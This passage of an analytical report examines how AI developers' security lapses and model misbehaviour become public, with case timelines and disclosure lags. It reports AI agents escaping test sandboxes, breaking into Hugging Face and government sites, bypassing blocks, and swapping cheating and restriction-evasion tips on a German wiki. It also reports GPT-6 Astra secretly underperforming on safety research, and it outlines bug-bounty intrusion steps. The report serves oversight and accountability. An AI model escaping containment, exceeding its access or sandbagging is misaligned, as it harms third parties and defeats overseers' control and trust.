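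The October 2026 OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations. Around September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Camera footage allegedly showed an engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not allowed to use it. On October 5, he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet.

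Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI told the FBI about the device and dismissed the engineer. The FBI arrested him on October 9. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

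If the allegations are true, security failed at least twice to keep an employee out of a room he was not allowed to use. But staff found the device quickly, within about two days. The public doesn't know what the device recorded, because its contents were encrypted, or whom the recordings were for.

Whether a case like this becomes public depends partly on the company, which can choose not to call the police. OpenAI called the FBI in 2026 but not in 2023. Prosecutors also need a suspect they can arrest, which rules out most hackers who work for foreign governments. Leaving model weights poorly protected is not normally a crime, so if nobody has stolen them, prosecutors have nothing to charge.

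### What outside researchers can reach

Security researchers can find a weakness before a thief does, but they usually have to start with the systems they can reach from the internet. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz began examining DeepSeek, whose models had just made it famous. Fortune (2025) reports that "within minutes" Wiz found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained users' chats, operational details and secret keys that programs use to log in to other services, and visitors had full control over its contents. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz alerted the company.

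A mistake that basic suggests that nobody at DeepSeek was checking what the company had left open to the internet. But it provides little evidence about the company's internal controls, such as which employees can copy an unreleased model, or about how DeepSeek compares with companies that Wiz had no reason to examine that week.

Western developers have invited this kind of testing through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In September 2026 the security company Hacktron described how it had used one to get into OpenAI. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains the steps:

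1. The researchers uploaded a specially made image to OpenAI's public help forum and took control of the forum's server.
2. A flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including an employee. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.
3. The employee's Codex account had access to an internal store of OpenAI's code, where the researchers proposed a harmless change to prove that they had been there.

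OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. The researchers responsibly avoided looking at anything sensitive, so even they don't know how much a thief could have taken.

The dispute over Anthropic shows how differently two parties can describe one intrusion. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, sells AI security tools. In October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported on a draft of Cathedral's account of breaking into Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

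Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had got into a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software, and had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

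Cathedral presented its findings as proof of a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well the country protects its most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosed what it did inside the company's systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

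Both companies had money at stake. Cathedral was working for three federal agencies and its investors valued it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although every company struggles with this. His assessment seems fair. Cathedral did not show that it could have stolen Claude, but discussions of advanced models are research secrets, and Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of the activity.

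When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, his complaints included the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software. Few readers could have judged that complaint until outsiders broke in through such software.

The table of 21 exposures excludes these four cases from prosecutors and bug bounties because courts have not examined whether Google or OpenAI fell short of a security standard, and running a bounty that finds flaws is good practice. Someone applying a stricter standard might include all four, raising the security cases from four of 21 to eight of 25. Most of the added cases would involve a prosecuted theft or a way into a system from the internet. Weak internal controls would still appear mainly where somebody had exploited them and been caught.

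### What developers publish about protecting weights

Companies do describe some of their defences. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. At the time, it did not claim that its defences would stop sophisticated insiders or the hacking programmes of the most capable states.

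A speed limit on outgoing data gives staff time to notice a theft. A terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit a second, and about nine days at ten megabits a second. The protection therefore depends heavily on the exact limit and on whether anyone is watching, and an outsider can't check either from a public description.

Such descriptions can be compared with the five levels of security for model weights in a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But a company's statement that it is aiming for a level does not show that it has reached it.

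Anthropic has also admitted to weaknesses without identifying them. In a filing for its share sale, it said it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again (Johnson, 2026, *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this admission does not mean that Anthropic's security is worse than its competitors'. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, had demanded information about the safety and security of its products, so the agency may learn a good deal that the public does not.

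Outside auditors check some of AI developers' security. OpenAI and Anthropic hold standard certificates for information security, and business customers can ask to see the audit reports in confidence. The auditors check whether a company follows a list of ordinary controls, not whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. No outside assessor appears to have published a test of the latter for any frontier developer.

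Even the reassuring claims in the known cases come from the companies themselves. OpenAI said the 2023 hacker did not touch its source code, and Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach its weights. Both claims may well be true. Each company had better evidence than anyone else, but also the most to lose from finding otherwise.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep some security failures private. A public list of unfixed flaws would help thieves more than readers, and if thieves stole a dangerous model, people outside the company could be harmed too. Even flaws that a company has fixed may still exist elsewhere. OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a product that other companies also use. OpenAI told the maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI named the product publicly only in late July, almost two weeks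 after the attack became public. Naming Artifactory before JFrog had a fix could have put JFrog's other customers at risk. Cathedral also withheld the names of the software companies whose products it had exploited.

Companies sometimes keep more secret than this argument justifies. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the security company Penligent listed eight things that OpenAI had not yet disclosed, according to Fortune (2026). The list included details of the exploit, which OpenAI had good reason to withhold until others were safe. But it also included which models were involved and what task they had been given, and it is hard to see how either would help an attacker.

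OpenAI could also have announced the 2023 intrusion, in which a hacker read an internal forum, without explaining how it happened. Companies sometimes delay such announcements to avoid warning a suspect during a police investigation, but OpenAI had not gone to the police. Its silence did protect its reputation. This is a problem for the argument for secrecy, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that says it can't discuss security is protecting its defences or hiding that it has none.

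Confidential reporting would answer most of the objection. A developer could give a regulator or an independent auditor details it can't safely publish, and the regulator could then tell the public whether the company had met a standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does roughly this. It stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least once every three years, keeps the details secret and publishes an annual summary of the results.

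The regulator would need expert staff, and its files would attract spies. It would also have to publish something. After Cathedral's break-in, Anthropic informed federal officials, and Cathedral's report circulated inside the government, where a senior official said it had raised national-security concerns. The public found out because a newspaper obtained a draft.

A duty to report would not be enough, because a company can only report a theft it has noticed. The regulator or auditor would also have to test the defences, as the nuclear inspectors do.

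## What can outsiders see of models used inside the companies?

Weak security usually becomes public only after someone has exploited it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without release, similarly tends to become public only when a model does something to another organisation.

Outsiders have fewer ways to learn about safety problems in a model that stays inside the company. Customers don't use it, so they can't complain about it, and the developer may never publish a system card for it. Outside testers mostly see models that are about to be released. Employees know more, but only a few of them may work with a particular model, and US law doesn't require the company to announce most of what they see.

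The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes a research prototype with extra training in persistence and in working with other agents, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers. A few staff used the prototype, and OpenAI never planned to release it. If it had stayed in its test environment, the public would probably not know it existed.

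Internal models also often run with fewer safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Developers remove some safeguards deliberately, because they have to test a model without the usual restrictions to learn the most it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that when their models broke into other organisations, the companies had switched off protections used in their public products. Chan concluded that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model internally. He didn't point to an incident that this gap had caused, but if he is right, even careful readers of system cards learn little about internal use.

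### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Staff at OpenAI saw parts of the problem three times before Hugging Face saw any of it. In late May, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal system and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. Staff then learned from the outage in early July that agents had taken control of the internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered.

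The next day, agents got out again. They broke into Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and on July 17 OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about the agents' activity inside the company's own network. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

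In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was accurate, but readers could easily have missed that the discovery came three days after the victim's announcement. OpenAI published the full timeline five weeks later.

OpenAI's role would probably have become public anyway, because Hugging Face had gone to the police and its investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. It is harder to guess what would have happened with a less watchful victim. OpenAI would still have learned what its agents had done, since its own monitoring produced the July 19 alert, but it would then have had to choose whether to tell anyone besides the victim.

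OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI had set the terms of the review, however. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the review covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to a plane-crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University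 of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the companies for access, so they have to consider how hard they can push.

Both objections are reasonable, but the three researchers could study how the agents had reasoned and worked together, which Hugging Face could not have reconstructed from its own servers.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosed three incidents about a week later. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one Claude model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The models could do this partly because Anthropic had accidentally left them with internet access.

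Without the review, at least the two break-ins that the victims had missed would probably have stayed hidden. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic announced a fourth case of a model accessing another organisation's systems without permission in September.

Much less is known about Meta. In early August the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) attributes the escape to a badly configured test environment. Neither account identifies who discovered the break-in. It might have become public without Meta's help if the victim discovered it, but probably not if Meta found it while checking its records after OpenAI's announcement.

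The public learned of the case at Google from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in September that the company's Gemini model had hacked into other companies during a test. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of similar events, so Google would not have been the first to admit one. If Google already knew about the break-in over the summer, it passed up an easy opportunity to disclose it. But it may have found out later, or told the affected companies privately. We can't tell from the newspaper story alone whether Google would eventually have announced it.

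Incident collections can obscure these differences. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and an official investigation by Alabama in one entry. Anyone counting entries would find one event, although three companies had separately lost control of a model.

### The German wiki

While some OpenAI agents were leaving messages on the company's internal system, others were doing something similar on the open internet. Over about two months from May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. They used its pages to swap answers to tasks OpenAI had set them, and tips on cheating and getting round the company's restrictions.

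Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They and their colleagues published a report on September 4, and Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) the same day.

The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. The edits came at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of technical problems that companies use to train and test models. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

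None of this was conclusive, because anyone can choose a username and Microsoft has many cloud customers. Visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI were stronger evidence, especially because the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards. OpenAI confirmed its role the day after publication.

The wiki's moderator, who was outside OpenAI, had noticed the edits much earlier and began deleting pages in June. The agents responded by creating backups. The moderator, like Hugging Face a month later, could see the damage but didn't know who was responsible. Anyone could have read the agents' messages for months, but the public learned of them only after researchers went looking.

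Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The company also denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to stay silent.

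Those denials concern the lawyers, not whether executives decided to keep the incident quiet, and Nolan notes that OpenAI's public statement did not say when it learned of the activity. The spokesperson said the company had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The two groups of agents seem to have been separate. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents on the wiki had permission to use the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face had to escape first. But OpenAI's August report described agents exchanging messages on an internal system in May, and the wiki would have been highly relevant to readers who wanted to know how far that behaviour had spread.

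OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The objection was fair, since anyone can edit the wiki, but agents that keep posting while a moderator deletes their work are at least abusing the site. The company also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. That explains why it couldn't comment on the findings in advance, but it didn't need to see the report to disclose what its own agents had done.

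After confirming the incident, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish a framework within weeks. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. Still, OpenAI did not need a standard to publish a short notice.

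Some officials may have known about the wiki before the public did. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about it, but would not say when. But US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

The wiki might have become public without the researchers, because several employees were evidently willing to talk. But an employee's account of messages on an obscure German website would have been hard to prove without the pages themselves, and a reporter with only the pages would have needed an insider to establish what OpenAI knew.

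More cases turned up once people knew what to look for. Within hours of the Reuters story, an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, asked his AI agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed.

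The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but on most of the sites they couldn't tell which company was running the agents. Some of those agents may therefore belong to a developer with no such incidents on the public record.

### Government websites

OpenAI's agents also got into government systems. On June 18, 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server but, as far as they knew, had not reached any personal Medicare information.

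OpenAI told the Australian government about the case, which became public in late September, about three months after it happened. On September 28 the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It named four agencies whose sites the models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI and cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

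The website's defences blocked the agent more than once, but a blocked request looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal, a careless programmer or an AI agent in a test. OpenAI had the records that could connect the requests to one of its models. If OpenAI had not notified the government, the requests would probably have remained unexplained in the server log.

The company has also confirmed that its agents misbehaved on the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, Parekh reports. Outsiders could sometimes find evidence in these cases too. An independent report based on data from the research firm Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade database between April and June and had bypassed a filter meant to stop them. A security expert at Stanford called this borderline hacking and very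 aggressive scraping (the automated copying of web pages), so it is debatable whether it counts as a safety shortfall.

By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations and was still reviewing its past activity. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company was starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. It published summaries without naming the organisations, leaving each to decide whether to identify itself. The public may therefore learn more about the cases involving governments, which answer to voters, than about those involving companies that would rather not publicise a breach.

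Some victims can't come forward because they don't know they are victims. OpenAI's review found that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-sharing sites. The company had most of the images removed but said it could not notify the users. Without its announcement, they would have had no way to learn what had happened.

One escape became public quickly even though OpenAI described no break-in at another organisation. On September 20 an agent escaped its test environment. The company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the episode within a week, when it paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. By then Reuters had exposed the wiki, Australia was asking questions and journalists were watching the company closely, whereas the same escape in April might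 have gone unreported.

### Comparing the cases

All these cases involve models that did something their developers had not intended during training or testing. They became public in very different ways:

| Case | Who found it | How the public learned | Likely to become public otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Announcements by both | Yes |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic | Its own announcement | Probably not, for at least two |
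| Meta | Unclear | Confirmation by Meta | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Newspaper report | Unclear |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | OpenAI, then outside researchers | Researchers' report and Reuters | Possibly, through insiders |
| OpenAI, Australian websites | Apparently OpenAI | Statements by the company and officials | Probably not |

The cases also influenced each other. Hugging Face made its announcement before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had quietly repaired its servers, the public might not have heard about Anthropic's incidents that summer.

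The run of break-outs reported between July and September 2026 is poor evidence that models had suddenly become harder to control. Agents had been sending requests to the UN database since April and editing DseWiki since May, but companies didn't begin checking their records, and outsiders didn't begin searching the web, until July. More capable models may also have contributed, but the publication dates can't show how much.

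The table of 21 exposures leaves out four of these cases: the wiki, the government websites, and the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models. Adding them would double the number involving internal deployment, from four of 21 (19 percent) to eight of 25 (32 percent). OpenAI's share would stay at 48 percent (12 of 25). Arguably, the wiki and the government websites belong in the same row as Hugging Face, because all three came from weak control over agents in training and testing. OpenAI would then have ten of 23 cases, or 43 percent.

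### Tens of thousands of incidents

The published cases are a small part of what the companies are examining. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to anonymous sources quoted in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). The incidents included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get past monitoring. Many had not become public, and the sources expected the total to grow.

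That number is probably less alarming than it sounds, because it covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including unsuccessful attempts. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave in order to find problems before release.

The companies also run so many tests that the same company could truthfully report a handful of incidents or thousands, depending on what it counts as an incident. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, possibly without any reaching a real victim. In its July review, by contrast, Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real organisations and found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000.

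A useful figure would therefore separate attempts from successes and provoked from unprovoked behaviour, and include the total number of runs. The sources gave Mills none of this, and outsiders can't work it out. The report is good evidence that the companies have far more material than they have published, but it gives little indication of how dangerous that material is or which of the two has more. It has no comparable information on Google, Meta or xAI.

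Even the companies may not have an accurate count of incidents. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of long transcripts, so the companies use AI tools to pick out the suspicious ones. Gioino reports that Alan Chan called the tools used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If he is right, the companies' own reviewers are missing some incidents.

### A failure that only OpenAI could measure

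On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a failure that harmed no one outside the company. OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without disclosing it. The model abandoned approaches that were working or described obstacles that did not exist.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well under both descriptions.

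Astra's drop in performance coincided with signs that it had ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The problem was that the model pretended to try. Developers that rely on their models to make later models safer could mistake deliberate failure for evidence that a safety method doesn't work.

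Outsiders would have struggled to discover this. A user who receives bad code usually can't tell whether the model held back or wasn't good enough, and OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI also found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Only OpenAI had the intermediate versions of the model needed to show that. An outside researcher could have tried a cruder comparison on the released model, but only after suspecting the problem.

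The finding is not in itself a safety shortfall, since OpenAI looked for the behaviour, measured it and published the result, including its failure to identify the exact cause. Nor does the finding show that Claude or Gemini works harder on safety research, since Anthropic and Google would have to run the same comparison and publish the results before outsiders could compare the models.

### Models that may never be released

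Later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

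The article draws on so many sources that it is unlikely to reflect one employee's grievance. OpenAI's findings about Astra also make the claims about hidden behaviour more believable. But the sources were anonymous, and the article gives no test results or dates that an outsider could check. It is evidence of what employees fear, but it does not reveal a particular shortfall.

The companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

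Anthropic's remark is relevant to one of the options employees at both companies were debating, which was to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from criminals, but outsiders would never get to test them, and the companies might never publish system cards for them.

The public would probably still hear about what such models achieve. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A company has much more reason to announce a proof like that than to announce what went wrong while it was testing the model.

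## How long does a practice last before it is exposed?

The public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face within days, but didn't learn about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI for more than a year. Such a delay has two parts: the time from the start of the practice or event until the company knows about it, and the time from then until the public does. Better monitoring can shorten only the first part, and a duty to publish can shorten only the second.

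### Eight lags

| Case | Start | Company knew | Public knew | Lag before the company knew | Lag after the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Unknown | From the start | May 2024 | None | Unknown |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Late 2022 | From the start | June 4, 2024 | None | At least 17 months |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | A few months at most | About 15 months |
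| Rushed tests of GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | April 2024 | July 2024 | None | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agents' internal message board | May 12, 2026 | About May 26 | By August 6 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | May 24, 2026 | About June 21 | September 4 | 4 weeks | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare site | June 18, 2026 | Unknown | Late September | Unknown | Unknown |
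| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20 | July 16 (from the victim), July 21 (from OpenAI) | 9 days | 1 day |

OpenAI's technical report gives the company's internal dates for the message board and the break-in. Fortune (2026) described the message board on August 6, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's date for the break-in. For GPT-4o, Sun Journal cites an OpenAI representative who said he had warned company leaders in April that time for testing would be tight.

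For every case except the Australian one, the dates show whether more of the lag came before or after the company knew. Most or all of it came after in six of those seven cases, and most came before in the Hugging Face case. These cases don't show that developers usually spot their failures quickly, because employees can only leak what someone inside has noticed. A failure that the company never notices can reach the public only through a victim or an outside researcher, if at all.

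DseWiki, the German website that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, shows why the time a developer takes to notice a practice should be separated from the time it then keeps quiet. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, treats the whole delay as a failure to notice, and writes that nothing in OpenAI's monitoring flagged the edits. But *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a timeline that shows visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses on June 21 and 22, just before the activity died out. If those visitors were staff investigating the agents, OpenAI noticed after about four weeks and kept quiet for another eleven. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity, so the June date is an inference.

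### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and that the review included finding out what the model could do. It wrote that it had used this process on several models, including GPT-4. A reader could reasonably have assumed that no member of the public had used GPT-4 before the board approved it.

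In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot with Bing users in India. It mixed in answers from an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, without asking the board first. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

Part of the problem was visible almost immediately. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum, according to Fortune (2023). Hardly anyone noticed until the following February, when Microsoft gave more people access. The chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. Reporters then found the November complaint.

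In one of Microsoft's first explanations, an executive tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later admitted that his team had missed some cases. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well have been true of the feature at first, but the statement did not indicate that Microsoft had since added a newer model.

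By February 2023, then, anyone could read that a Microsoft chatbot had behaved oddly in India. Outsiders could not tell which model had written the answers or whether the safety board had approved it. (They still can't tell whether GPT-4 wrote the particular answers that the user complained about.)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022, heard from others that Microsoft had run the test without going through the board. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman to spend more on safety. He resigned in April 2024, and Roose (2024) reported the allegation in the *New York Times* on June 4.

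Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After publication, he reversed himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited live test, with an early version of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it approved the test later. The *Times* updated its story, but NZ Herald had already republished the first version, which still carries the denial, so someone who finds that copy today would think the facts were still in dispute.

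Microsoft's admission is strong evidence for the central claim, because the company had no reason to invent it. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards rests on Kokotajlo's word. The test was small, and nobody has linked it to a serious injury. But the board was supposed to review models before the public used them, and it reviewed the most powerful model it had yet dealt with only after the public had used it.

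Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described another attempt to avoid a safety review when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO*). The article doesn't date the conversation, so the case can't be added to the table as a ninth row.

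### What makes a lag long or short

Money is one reason insiders wait to speak out. Employees who are dismissed for speaking out usually lose any shares that have not yet vested, and OpenAI's exit agreements meant that those who spoke out after leaving could lose their vested shares too. Kokotajlo's vested shares were most of what he owned.

Most insiders who give their names have already left their companies. All five OpenAI insiders whom Roose named as members of Kokotajlo's group were former employees, while several current employees supported its open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. At least 17 months passed between the Indian test and its exposure, and Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI for all but about two of them. He may have learned of the test some time after it happened, but the delay clearly depended more on when he left than on how long he took to find a reporter.

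People also leave for reasons unrelated to the shortfall they know about. In November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the company rehired Altman. Six months later, several prominent insiders had quit and accused it of abandoning its principles, according to Goldman (2024). Nothing about the Indian test had changed in between. If the staff had stayed loyal, the test might have taken years longer to become public. Even in June 2024, Platformer observed that most employees seemed content.

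Reporters add some delay because they usually want more than one source before they print an accusation. The *New York Times* had two for the forum intrusion, and Reuters had at least two for each of its claims about how OpenAI handled the wiki. Shaw's denial shows why this caution is sensible, since a reporter with only one former employee's word against a flat denial could easily have dropped the India claim.

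Publication follows discovery much more quickly when anyone can inspect the evidence. Researchers found the agents' pages on DseWiki in late August, and Reuters reported on them on September 4. The pages had been public since May, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone outside OpenAI connected them with the company.

An outside victim can expose a practice within days, but only if it notices and wants to publish. When agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems in July, the company told the public three days after the intrusion ended. An earlier episode took three months to become public. On May 26, OpenAI's agents used login tokens that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left in public to create a repository on the site, and set up a small relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI described this in its technical report three months later, and said it had no evidence of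 a link to the July attack. The May activity did far less damage, and Hugging Face may never have noticed it.

The internal message board had no outside victim. It took about 12 weeks to become public, and might have taken much longer if some of the agents that used it had not later attacked someone.

### Lasting practices and single events

A lasting practice often has no obvious beginning, which is why it is still unknown when OpenAI's exit agreements started. A single event is easier to date, because logs record when an intruder got in and a victim remembers when the servers malfunctioned.

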